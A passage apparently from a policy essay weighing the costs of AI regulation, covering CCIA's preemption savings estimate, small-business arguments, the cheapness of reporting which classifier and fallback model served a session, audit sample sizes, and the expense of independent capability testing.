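The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what reporting a fallback share would cost.

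Matt Schruers, who heads the association, also argues that inconsistent state rules are especially hard on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a good argument for one common format, but a weaker one against rules that cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, because very few small businesses can afford to train one.

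The six entries should take little work to produce, because a developer already has to know which classifier is running and which model answered to operate and bill for the service. Fable 5's change log for its first 23 days would have needed about five lines. An auditor would need a random sample of about 7,300 sessions per tier to check a reported fallback share of 5% to within half a percentage point.

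Independent tests of capability cost much more, because they require specialists, computing time and months of work. Anthropic has promised the US government staff and computing for joint testing. This reduces the government's costs, but a regulator that relies on a developer's staff and machines also relies on the developer's goodwill. The European Commission can demand access by law, so the EU is probably shorter of skilled evaluators than of access.
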